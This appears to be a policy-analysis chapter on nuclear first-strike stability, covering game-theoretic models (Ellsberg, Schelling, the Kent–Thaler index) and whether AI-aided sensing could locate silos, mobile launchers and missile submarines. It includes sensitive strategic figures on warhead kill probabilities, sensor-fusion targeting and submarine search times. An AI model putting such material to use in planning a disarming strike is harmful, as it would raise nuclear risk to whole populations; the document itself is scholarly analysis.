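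The result does not carry over to a nuclear first strike unless war is already certain. If each side in the example suffered another 100 of damage in any nuclear war, say from effects on the climate, the critical risk at 99 per cent confidence would rise from 0.06 to 0.53, because striking makes the extra damage certain while waiting may avoid it. The extra damage cancels out only if the leader is sure that the rival will attack anyway. Tan assumes something close to this, since his players are already racing and each takes the other's acceleration for granted. Likewise, once a leader believes nuclear war is inevitable, the prospect of a worse war is no longer a reason to wait.

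### The state that fears being disarmed

A state that fears a disarming strike is also under pressure to attack first, even if it has no hope of disarming its rival. Ellsberg illustrated this with a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would hardly affect what it stood to lose by striking first and would do little to deter it. But they would greatly increase what it stood to lose if America struck first, and greatly improve America's prospects in such an attack. Soviet leaders would therefore need less evidence of an attack before they preferred to strike, and would have more reason to expect one.

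The same thing happens in the example, where the stronger state has the disarming capability and its weaker rival doesn't. The weaker state can't disarm the stronger one, so it rates striking first at −95, and its critical risk starts at 0.95. If it comes to believe that the stronger state could disarm it, being struck first would mean losing its arsenal as well as its cities and having to accept whatever the victor demanded. It rates that outcome at −150 instead of −100, so its critical risk falls to 95/150, or 0.63, even though its own weapons haven't improved.

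The weaker state's estimate of the danger also rises. Its analysts can repeat the stronger state's calculation and see that an opponent who once needed to be 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking first may now need to be only 14 per cent sure. The weaker state's own critical risk of 0.63 is still high, and its government would have to be very frightened to start a war it expected to lose. It is more likely to try to avoid losing its weapons in a first strike, by dispersing them or preparing to launch them on warning. Some of these measures look much like preparations to attack.

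### When fear compounds

A weaker state that fears a disarming strike may attack first, which gives the stronger state reason to fear an attack too. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling asked whether this mutual fear could turn a small chance of attack into a large one, even between two rational people who understood their predicament. He compared it to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other will shoot first.

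Schelling's answer is that when both players are calculating, their fears of attack do not keep increasing each other. In the later book version, *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1980), each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best outcome for both, but each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, because of madness, an accident or others misjudging what it wants, and both know what that chance is.

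If the chance is 20 per cent on each side, a plan to hold back is worth 0.64 and a plan to attack 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The decision changes at 50 per cent. Below that, each country can see that the other lacks sufficient reason to attack, so neither needs to worry that the other will attack out of fear. If the chance for one country rises even slightly above 50 per cent, its opponent will attack in self-defence, and the country itself, knowing this, will attack too.

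Fear compounds when it changes the likelihood of an attack by degrees. The nervous householder becomes more likely to fire, the burglar notices and becomes more nervous, and so on. Schelling described this with a pair of linked equations. In a simple version, each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking whatever the other does, plus some fraction of the chance it thinks the other will attack. If the fraction is a half, both chances settle at 4 per cent. If it is nine-tenths, they settle at 20 per cent. If the fraction is 1 or more, both chances rise until an attack is certain.

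Even if nobody panics, two governments can make war more likely by responding to each other's alerts. Each time one readies more weapons and gives commanders more freedom to use them, an accident or a misjudged launch becomes a little more likely. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both sides had a low critical risk. A disarming capability is less dangerous in this respect when only one side has it, because the weaker state still has good reason to wait.

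Schelling also found that the ability to surprise an enemy can be a handicap. Suppose one country has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and its opponent a 20 per cent chance. The opponent does better by attacking (0.2) than by holding back (0.12). The first country knows this and attacks as well, and both end up with 0. If the opponent were unable to attack by surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking, both countries would hold back, and the opponent would get 0.08. Schelling concluded that a country in this position should visibly reduce its own ability to surprise its enemy, or even pay to improve the enemy's alert system. He compared this to one of two distrustful business partners buying the other a padlock for their shared vault.

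A state that develops a disarming capability therefore has a selfish reason to care whether its rival feels safe. But to reassure its rival, it has to be able to show that it has given up the capability, and a tracking program is much harder to renounce in public than a missile.

### The Kent–Thaler index

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, whose earlier study had helped turn McNamara against missile defences, looked for a way to measure both sides' temptation to strike first. He writes in his RAND memoir that the usual test of deterrence had long bothered him. It compared what the Soviet Union would lose by striking first with what it would lose if nobody struck, which was nothing, so an attack always looked foolish. Kent thought that leaders in a crisis would also ask what they could lose by waiting. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) therefore compared what a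 side would lose by striking first with what it might lose by going second. Kent and Thaler turned this comparison into an index the next year.

They defined a side's cost as the share of its people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's that it fails to destroy. If each side lost 70 per cent, the cost to each would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The index for two sides A and B is

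(A's cost of going first / A's cost of going second) × (B's cost of going first / B's cost of going second).

It equals 1 if neither side gains anything by going first, and 0 if either can strike first at no cost at all.

In the invented example, a state that goes first loses 5 + 90(1 − *p*) and one that goes second loses 100. Because peace is worth 0, each side's ratio equals its critical risk, and the index is the product of the two critical risks. (This leaves out Kent's extra term for damage not done to the enemy.) If neither side can disarm the other, the index is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. If only the stronger state is 90 per cent confident of disarming the other, the index is 0.14 × 0.95, or 0.13, and it falls to 0.09 if the weaker state rates being struck first at −150 instead of −100. If both sides are 90 per cent confident, the index is 0.14 × 0.14, or 0.02.

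Very different situations can have the same index. The index would also be 0.13 if each side thought it had a 65 per cent chance of disarming the other. Each side's critical risk would then be about 0.37, whereas in the one-sided case the stronger state's is 0.14 and the weaker state's is 0.95. Someone who wanted to know which government to reassure would need each side's ratio. Kent normally used the index to compare one set of forces with another and drew no conclusions from its absolute level.

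The choice of formula is also somewhat arbitrary, as the Los Alamos physicist Gregory Canavan pointed out in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (1997). Some analysts used the ratio of the two costs and others used the difference, and these usually gave similar answers. Some Russian analysts used only the cost of going second, which gave very different answers. In the example, the stronger state's cost of going second is 100 whether or not it can disarm its rival, so a measure based only on that cost would not reflect the change in that state's temptation to strike first.

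Canavan's calculations show how better targeting affects the ratio. He modelled two equal forces of 1,000 vulnerable missiles, each carrying three warheads. When a warhead had a 40 per cent chance of destroying the missile it was aimed at, the cost of going first was about the same as the cost of going second. When destruction was almost certain, the cost of going first was only about a quarter of the cost of going second.

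Kent's team found that the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s were fairly stable because each side had enough hidden or protected weapons even on an ordinary day. The team also found that cutting weapons could reduce stability, for example if a country kept fewer submarines and the same proportion at sea, and that putting forces on alert early in a crisis could increase stability. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode stability, though a defence small enough to stop only accidental launches or attacks by other countries might not.

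The result about alerts holds only for the vulnerability of the weapons, which is all the index measures. Kent left out stress, bad information and mistakes about the enemy's intentions because he didn't think anyone could quantify them. Dispersing missiles makes them safer from attack, but it may also convince a nervous rival that war is coming.

### When a first-strike advantage does not lead to war

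The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) that an advantage in striking first need not lead to an attack, although Ellsberg's threshold makes it seem that a large enough advantage eventually will. Powell studied crisis models that remain completely stable despite this advantage, and identified four general conditions that guarantee such stability. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, when stability depends on how several factors interact.

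Leaders in a crisis can also back down, which the example has so far left out. Suppose conceding means a loss of 10 for the leader and ends the danger of attack. At 90 per cent confidence, the loss from a first strike is 14, so conceding is better however likely an attack had seemed. If both sides are in this position and know it, neither has much reason to fear that the other will strike, so neither acts on the first-strike advantage, even though it still exists.

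Once a leader is more than about 94 per cent confident of disarming the rival, the leader expects to lose less by striking than by conceding. Even at 90 per cent confidence, a leader who saw more than about a 4 per cent chance of being attacked after conceding would prefer to strike. A state facing a rival that can disarm it might well doubt that conceding once would be enough to prevent an attack.

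Fear of a first strike could also make governments avoid confrontations. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) found in a formal model that conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. A disarming capability could still increase the overall risk of nuclear attack. If it cut the number of serious crises to a quarter but made each one five times as likely to end in a nuclear attack, the overall risk would rise by 25 per cent. A low critical risk during a crisis is not enough to show how dangerous the world has become, because the number of crises may change too.

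### Desperate and fatalistic leaders

Paul Davis, a RAND analyst, doubted that leaders would reason this way. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he wrote nine short scenarios in which someone plausibly decides on a first strike, compared them with research on human error, and sketched rule-based computer models of how a leader might judge a situation. Most of the imagined decisions came from desperation and fatalism. The people making them felt they had to act, and few had worked out that they would gain by it.

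Davis was particularly worried that three ideas might take hold in a crisis: that total war is inevitable and close, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first, and that striking second would be far worse than striking first. In Ellsberg's terms, a leader who believes the first two has decided that *q* is close to 1. The third is a belief about the payoffs. A leader who holds all three may strike even with little hope of success. In the example, a leader who is certain of being attacked and has no chance of disarming the enemy still prefers striking, with a payoff of −95, to waiting, with a payoff of −100.

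One of the scenarios is close to what people now fear from AI. A leader is convinced that a final war is about to begin. Intelligence breakthroughs allow the leader's side to find and destroy a substantial fraction of the enemy's alerted nuclear forces, including some that the enemy thinks are safe. Before the enemy is fully alert, the leader orders a surprise attack on its nuclear weapons and their command system, hoping that the enemy will surrender without retaliating. The leader partly justifies the attack as pre-emption, but Davis did not count it as true pre-emption because no enemy attack was imminent.

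Davis also thought that people under stress would not average the possible results as the formula does. A strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth −14 on average, but the actual result would be either −5 or −95. In one of his illustrative tables of decision rules, a cautious leader rates an option mixed at best if its worst case is very bad, however good the expected result, while an optimist may rate the same option good. Ordinary caution would therefore make a disarming strike less likely than the critical risk suggests, but a desperate leader might attack well below the threshold.

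Davis thought peacetime politics gave grounds for optimism, because leaders are seldom overawed by technical calculations and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. He was less confident about leaders after days of crisis, or about military commanders to whom they had delegated authority. Davis invented the scenarios himself and said that his models could not be validated against events. The scenarios are therefore not measurements, and are most useful as a list of ways a government could go wrong while its analysts' calculations still favoured waiting.

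He recommended war games and better briefings to keep dangerous ideas from taking hold, but acknowledged that some of these ideas could be correct. Briefings can't change the fact that going second is much worse than going first if the forces really are vulnerable.

### Four cases of capability and belief

Geist and Lohn argued in their 2018 report that a tracking system can be dangerous even if it only seems capable. The figures below use the example to compare the danger from a real capability with the danger from an imagined one. They assume that the stronger state knows what its own forces can do, and that a real capability gives it a 90 per cent chance of success.

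| The stronger state's disarming capability | Stronger state's critical risk | Weaker state's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and its rival believes in it | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Real, but its rival does not believe in it | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Not real, but its rival believes in it | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Not real, and its rival does not believe in it | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A crisis is most dangerous when one state can carry out a disarming strike and its rival believes it can. Both governments then have less reason to wait, and each knows this about the other. In peacetime, though, the weaker state at least knows that its weapons are vulnerable, and will try to hide or protect them before the stronger state can use its advantage.

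If a state can carry out a disarming strike but its rival doesn't believe it can, there is no mutual alarm, and relations may look calm. The weaker state sees no need to change anything, so its forces stay exposed. This is the best opportunity for a surprise attack in peacetime, but the stronger state still needs a reason to prefer war to peace. If the weaker state suddenly learned during a crisis that it was vulnerable, it would have little time to do anything except prepare to launch.

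If the stronger state cannot carry out a disarming strike but its rival believes it can, the stronger state has no more reason to attack than before. The danger comes from the weaker state, which may put its forces on hair-trigger alert and mistake a false alarm for the attack it expects. The stronger state can deny having the capability, but a state that had it would say the same. An analyst who calculated the Kent–Thaler index from the actual forces would get a reassuring 0.90 and overlook the danger created by the weaker state's mistaken belief.

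If the stronger state cannot disarm its rival and nobody believes it can, shared vulnerability continues as before. But its leaders may misjudge their own forces. Suppose their advisers tell them that a strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the rival, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The leaders expect a loss of 14, so they attack at a level of risk at which they would otherwise have waited. The average loss from the attack is actually 86.

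## Finding and destroying missiles and submarines

How well a disarming strike would work depends partly on how the rival bases its missiles. An attacker knows where the silos are and only needs to hit them hard enough. A mobile launcher is much easier to destroy than a silo, but it can drive away while the warhead is in flight. A Russian or Chinese submarine on patrol may be anywhere in an area about the size of India, and an American one has several times as much ocean to hide in. AI mainly helps find targets, so it matters least against silos.

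### Silos

Satellites have photographed Soviet and Russian missile bases since the early 1960s, so secrecy does almost nothing to protect a silo. The Air Force was already locating Soviet air bases in the 1950s, when most strategists at RAND thought the country was too large and too closed for anyone to find them. A programme called Wringer had questioned more than 300,000 people who came back from the Soviet Union after the war, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Spy planes and then the Corona satellites added photographs. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, tell this story as a warning, because they think experts have since repeated the RAND strategists' mistake with mobile weapons.

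A silo protects a missile mainly through its strength. Leitenberg (2026) points out that an attacker who can destroy a missile in the open may lose that ability when the missile is placed in a hardened silo. Whether the attacker can regain it depends on the accuracy and yield, or explosive power, of its warheads.

Missiles have become much more accurate. In the mid-1980s, half the warheads from the most advanced American ballistic missile would have landed within 183 metres of their target. By 2010, according to Press, that distance had fallen to 90 to 120 metres, and new fuzes that vary the height of the explosion have since helped about as much as cutting it to 60 metres would.

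*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) estimates that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has a chance of 80 per cent or more today. Submarine missiles, once useful mainly against cities and airfields, now threaten silos too. Land-based missiles were already better at destroying silos in 1985, when two Minuteman warheads aimed at the same silo had a 79 per cent chance of destroying it. That chance is now about 96 per cent. An attacker who aimed two Minuteman warheads at each of 100 silos would have left about 21 intact in 1985 and would leave about four today.

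An attacker can also aim more warheads at each silo. Planners used to send two at most, because the explosion of one could destroy others arriving after it. Press argues that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. If warheads fail independently, the 96 per cent figure for a pair implies that each has an 80 per cent chance of success, and adding a third would cut the expected number of surviving silos from four in 100 to fewer than one. But all three may fail together if the silos are stronger than the attacker thinks.

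Better accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a hard target grows with the cube root of its yield, so an attacker who halves the typical miss distance can destroy the same target with an eighth of the yield. The typical miss distance of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, and Press calculates that a warhead with about one sixty-fourth of the old yield would now be as effective.

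Smaller warheads spread less radioactive fallout, and accurate ones can destroy silos by exploding in the air. During the Cold War, destroying hard targets required ground-level explosions, which contaminate large amounts of soil and throw it into the atmosphere. Lieber and Press argue that some attacks could now produce virtually no fallout. In Ellsberg's terms, less fallout raises the attacker's payoff from a successful first strike, which lowers the critical risk even if the chance of success stays the same.

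Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the 2017 article in the journal that had published it, and Lieber and Press replied in the same exchange, *New Era or New Error?* (2019). The percentages for silos are easier to defend than a general claim that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable. These percentages apply to targets whose position the attacker already knows, and only if the missile is still in the silo when the warhead arrives. A state that launches on warning can fire its missiles before then.

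Building more silos than missiles is a less dangerous response to the threat of a disarming strike than launching on warning. An attacker would need about 640 warheads to put two on each of the roughly 320 silos in China's new fields, loaded or not. That is more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. At the 96 per cent kill rate, about four of the first 100 loaded missiles would survive.

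AI contributes little to attacks on missile silos. Missiles have become more accurate through better gyroscopes, accelerometers and fuzes, along with techniques such as matching a stored picture to the scene below. Machine learning might help an attacker work out which silos are loaded by sorting through years of images of convoys and maintenance crews. That would save warheads, but the attacker could also aim at every silo.

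### Mobile launchers

A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Roads and rough ground reduce the area, but it still grows with the square of the delay, so an attacker gains a great deal by acting faster.

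*Survivability of the Hardened Mobile Launcher*, a US thesis from the Cold War, modelled an attack by missiles that could change targets quickly, with the time needed to obtain intelligence and re-aim ranging from one minute to thirty. The attack was effective only when that time was very short. The thesis concluded that the launcher was very survivable with the technology then available or expected soon.

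The American government was trying to shorten the delay. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its road-mobile SS-25 missile, a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. The standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force, according to a declassified history that Long and Green cite from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Destroying that share would have limited the damage from Soviet retaliation but would not have come close to disarming the Soviet Union. By 1988 an Air Force analysis had found a way to re-aim ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes.

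#### Narrowing the search

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic emissions, offers two ways to find a launcher. An attacker can locate the source of a transmission by comparing how several receivers pick it up. Satellites alone can narrow the location to an area several kilometres across, which is too large to target with one warhead but may be small enough for an aircraft to search. If the attacker can also read the messages, their content may reveal the location. A launcher travels with vehicles that guard it, refuel it and feed its crew, and the people in them may discuss a clear road or a place to meet. An attacker who has listened for years may know which clearing a code name refers to.

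Photographs help rule out places where a mobile missile could be. An SS-25 and its vehicle weigh more than 100 tons, too heavy for many roads and most open country. Drones can watch an area for longer than a passing satellite can. The United States began developing a stealthy high-altitude drone to follow Soviet launchers, but cancelled it after the Cold War. A later stealth drone, the RQ-170, became public in 2009 and flew over Iran and Pakistan. Long and Green also point to small sensors that detect passing vehicles by their sound, vibration or magnetism. They cite a system developed for the war in Iraq as well, which combined signals from ground stations, aircraft and satellites quickly enough to locate a person on the telephone.

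It is hard to judge how well all this worked against Soviet missiles. The government has blacked out the two pages of the NSA history that cover the agency's contribution. Long and Green make a good case that the effort was serious and had some success, but much of their evidence on mobile missiles is indirect. They take no position on whether the United States could have carried out an effective first strike at any particular time.

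#### What machine learning adds

Human analysts cannot examine every image and signal from a country the size of China in time to be useful. A program can search them continuously, compare them with past patrols and alert an analyst when something resembles a launcher. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that such technology gives the United States and others a growing ability to attack even mobile nuclear forces.

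Mobile missile launchers are hard to identify because other large vehicles far outnumber them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on the road among 100,000 other large vehicles. A program correctly identifies 95 per cent of the launchers and misidentifies only 1 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers. It would flag 95 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, far too many targets for an attacker to destroy.

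Suppose a different kind of sensor, with the same error rates, then checks each report. About 90 real launchers and ten false ones would remain. Combining sensors can therefore achieve much more than improving one of them, and AI that does the combining might matter more than AI that only recognises shapes. But the second check would also reject some real launchers, bringing the total missed to about ten of the original 100. The calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a decoy that looks right to a camera and gives off convincing radio signals could fool both.

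#### Radar satellites

Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud. One technique combines echoes gathered along the satellite's path into a detailed picture, which is useful for finding parked vehicles. Another detects moving vehicles by changes in the echo's frequency. But a satellite in low orbit can observe any one place for only minutes at a time, so continuous tracking requires a constellation large enough to always have a satellite in view of the target.

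Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, examined an American plan for such a system in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007). Li doubted that it could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently. But he thought the American arsenal was so large that the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack even without such tracking.

Thomas MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, studied the problem in more detail. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and ran repeated simulations with random variations to see how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and how many weapons it would take to cover the possible locations. He simulated attacks on a weaker adversary and on one with forces comparable to the attacker's to work out how many satellites the attacker needed. He found that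 tracking would require 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and that the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

MacDonald also found that the system would be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. A missile crew can defeat radar that looks for movement by parking when it expects to be watched. It can also wait in a tunnel or under netting that blocks or scatters radar waves. The defender can add decoys or jam the radar with noise.

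The defender might also attack the satellites. Burdette (2025), who examined how well American satellites could withstand Chinese attacks in a war over Taiwan, says the usual view is that the attacker has an overwhelming advantage in space. Losing satellites would hamper a missile hunter more than most other users. An attacker can hit a port or runway using stored coordinates but needs live reconnaissance to hit a mobile launcher, according to *Rebalancing the Final Frontier*, a summary of Burdette's study in India's World. A larger constellation would be harder to destroy, but the defender needs only to interrupt coverage long enough for its launchers to move. Attacking the satellites would also be a warning that something worse was coming.

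Long and Green object that Li considered only radar satellites and ignored signals intelligence, ground sensors and stealthy drones. The same objection applies to MacDonald's thesis. Press complains that sceptics test each technology alone, although the Americans have always hunted with several at once. This criticism is fair against anyone who uses the radar studies to argue that no combination of sensors could work. But combining sensors requires access to the places where the launchers operate. A drone that survives over a country with weak air defences may not last long over Russia or eastern China, and someone has to install the ground sensors.

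#### Missile hunts in war

In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed success. People often cite this as proof that mobile missiles are safe.

Long and Green think the comparison is misleading. The Americans had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war. Iraqi crews received their orders by telephone line and courier, so there were few radio signals to intercept. The launchers were smaller than those for intercontinental missiles. The attackers used aircraft with conventional bombs, which are slower than ballistic missiles and have to hit more precisely. The pilots also took fewer risks than they might have taken to stop a nuclear missile.

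Some of these differences would disappear if a nuclear state copied Iraq. Long and Green reply that crews who depend on couriers and landlines receive orders slowly, are tied to certain places and are easily cut off. A state that did not expect to need its missiles within minutes might still accept these drawbacks.

The more recent evidence is mixed. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Israel combined intelligence, covert operations and conventional attacks in June 2025 to reduce Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. The result was impressive, given that Iran's missile forces had years to prepare, but Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. Destroying much of a conventionally armed missile force is a major success, but if even a few of the missiles Iran fired had carried nuclear warheads, the operation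 would have been a disaster for Israel. Israel also had far more freedom to fly over Iran than the United States could expect over China.

### Submarines

Radar waves and light don't travel far in seawater, but sound does, so submarine hunters mostly listen. How far they can hear depends on temperature and pressure. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again deeper down as the pressure rises. It bends towards the layer where it travels most slowly, and can stay there for hundreds of miles with little loss.

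#### How the Americans tracked Soviet submarines

The United States took advantage of this with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed. Early Soviet submarines had short-range missiles, so to threaten American cities they had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where SOSUS could detect them. Even at its best, the system could only locate a submarine to within a circle about 97 kilometres in radius, according to Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies. That is an area of almost 30,000 square kilometres. Aircraft and quiet attack submarines then searched for the Soviet submarine and followed it, sometimes for its entire patrol. Long and Green report that in 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following.

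In the 1970s the Soviet navy introduced submarines with longer-range missiles that could stay near home in "bastions", areas protected by ships, aircraft and other submarines. These waters were too shallow for sound to travel as far as in the deep Atlantic. American submarines could still wait outside a port and follow a Soviet submarine as it left, though many civilian analysts thought the United States could no longer track them. The US Navy also towed long lines of microphones closer to the bastions, and reportedly tapped undersea telephone cables that carried Soviet naval messages.

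Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines "on very short notice in almost any set of circumstances". Press says that at times the Americans were trailing all Soviet submarines, and that the Soviet Union often did not know how it was doing in this contest. He warns that a breakthrough can make a country's safest weapons its most exposed without any sign that this has happened.

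This history shows that missile submarines can be vulnerable, but not that they are vulnerable now. The American success depended on noisy Soviet submarines, favourable geography and years of practice, all of which have changed or could change.

#### What today's sensors can do

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years. Russia's newest boats may be nearly as quiet as America's. China's are noisier but improving. A retired American naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that the US Navy could not be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

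Background noise also makes submarines harder to detect. In the deep South China Sea, it can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In recent decades, shipping has made the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines operate, about ten times noisier each decade. Stefanick observes that such differences can shorten a listening device's range more than decades of work to make submarines quieter have.

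The table gives the ranges and conditions he reports. The listening figures come from a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| Method | What it can detect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Listening from the seabed | A slow submarine at 5–63 km, a fast one at 50–90 km | Noise, shallow water, jamming |
| Listening from a ship's towed line | A slow submarine at 1–6 km, a fast one at 3–49 km | The same, plus the ship is exposed |
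| Magnetic detection | A steel hull at about 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | Field weakens with the cube of distance |
| Electric detection | A hull at tens of metres | Natural electrical noise |
| Radar from above | Wakes of fast, shallow submarines in good conditions | Slow speed, depth, wind, jamming |
| Laser from above | Objects near the surface in clear water | Cloud, scattering of light, decoys |

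Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, can find submarines that make little noise themselves. But a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo, so it has a chance to leave. This is less of a problem for a country defending its home waters, which wants to keep intruders out and doesn't mind being heard.

A steel submarine distorts the earth's magnetic field, but at twice the distance the distortion is only an eighth as strong. More sensitive instruments, including quantum sensors, can therefore extend the detection range somewhat, but not enough to cover an ocean. They would also be easier to fool, because a decoy would only have to imitate a very weak signal.

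Satellites could look for submarines by their wakes, which can alter the temperature and movement of water at the surface. Radar can sometimes detect these changes, and the United States and the Soviet Union both spent years studying the method, starting in the 1970s. Recent Chinese calculations, like earlier American studies, show that the chance of detection falls sharply when a submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both. The chance also falls sharply when the wind is strong or when the radar is far away relative to its speed.

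Lasers go a little way into clear water but not through thick cloud, which covers 50 to almost 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait. Guanlan, a proposed Chinese satellite project, attracted attention when scientists working on it described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". It would measure the upper ocean, which does not require frequent passes or close spacing. Stefanick estimates that a satellite looking for submarines would have to fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second, and anything else about ten metres across would look like a target.

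#### Why a longer search may not be enough

A detector repeatedly classifies faint signals as either a submarine or noise. If its operators make it more sensitive, they miss fewer submarines but get more false alarms. A tracking program then links detections made at different times into a path. With too many false alarms, it produces convincing paths for submarines that do not exist and may lose the real one. Beyond a certain rate of false alarms, tracking fails even with unlimited computing power.

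Stefanick worked through a hypothetical search using assumptions that favour the hunter. Five Russian or Chinese missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres. The United States knows the boundaries of each area and sends two attack submarines to search it. Each attack submarine detects everything within ten kilometres, has no false alarms, and meets no opposition.

If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all five after 63 days. But if they move about, they may enter places that the hunters have already searched. Where *T* is the time needed to cover the area once, the chance of finding a given submarine by time *t* is roughly

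1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*).

This chance rises quickly at first and then more slowly, without ever reaching 100 per cent. It reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days, three times as long as one complete search. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and only 77 per cent after 180.

A disarming strike would be harder than this calculation suggests. The attacker has to know where all five submarines are at the same moment, so the first pair of hunters to find its target must follow it unnoticed until the others find theirs. An attacker would do better to begin trailing in peacetime, as each submarine leaves port, but that takes a large share of its attack submarines. The United States had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a crisis it would also want them for other jobs, such as protecting aircraft carriers.

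An attack submarine also risks being found while it searches for a missile submarine. If it would take 60 days on average to find its target, and the defender's sensors would take an average of 20 days to find it, the defender would succeed first three times out of four. A missile submarine can also deliberately pass friendly sensors so that they can detect anything following it. Russia and China are both building undersea sensor networks near home and have large stocks of mines.

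A decoy can be as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine. In shallow water, the sound loses some of the details that would distinguish it from the original. A Russian design bureau has advertised an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that is supposed to imitate a submarine and has a range of over 1,400 kilometres. Stefanick notes that its operational status is unknown, so it should count as a proposal for now.

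#### Could underwater drones follow every submarine?

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI may eventually coordinate swarms of drones to find and trail missile submarines. This would avoid the shortage of attack submarines, since a state could build many more drones, and drones need no crew.

Small drones lack the energy to follow a submarine for months, so they would have to pass it from one to another. The submarine's crew chooses the route, so a replacement must always be close by. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over ten kilometres, which he considers optimistic if they are to stay hidden. Covering ten million square kilometres of ocean would then take about 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or under repair. Bigger batteries would not help much, because the number needed depends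 mainly on how far the drones can signal without being heard. Nuclear-powered drones could last longer, but would approach attack submarines in size and cost.

Drones are a more plausible way to find submarines near ports and in straits, where there is less water to watch. The defender can also use drones there, and can recharge them from shore and doesn't have to keep them secret.

#### What AI can do with weak signals

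A program can learn to recognise a submarine's sound among the noises of ships, whales and weather, and can combine reports from many listening devices. Reviews of the research suggest that such programs work best when engineers combine them with knowledge of how sound travels in the ocean. According to Stefanick, they can improve on older methods when they have enough data to learn from, but they still perform worse when the signal is faint compared with the noise. Nobody has published a thorough test of how well they work as noise changes from place to place and season to season. The defender may benefit more from them, because it can record its own waters continuously and knows which sounds come from its own submarines.

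*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI, quantum sensors, sensors in space and advanced acoustics, the technologies that people most often say will expose submarines. Sanchez found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection. He expects gradual progress and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

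Other researchers expect much more. According to Asia Times, David Stupples argues that AI could combine data from many sources, work without tiring and learn to predict where submarines will go. An article by Quadir for City St George's, University of London, describes AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles as eroding the advantage that submarines get from silence. Prediction would narrow the search, but submarine commanders can vary their routes. A program also needs many confirmed sightings to learn from, and America's rivals have few, if any, of American missile submarines.

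China is building a sensor network that resembles the one Stupples has in mind. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks and ocean measurements in real time during an exercise near Vladivostok, which Graham and Singer regard as an early demonstration. The exercise is evidence that the two navies can share data, as any such network requires, but finding a quiet submarine in the open Pacific is much harder. The sensors are likely to work best in the South China Sea and nearby straits, where they threaten American attack submarines more than missile submarines, which do not need to go there.

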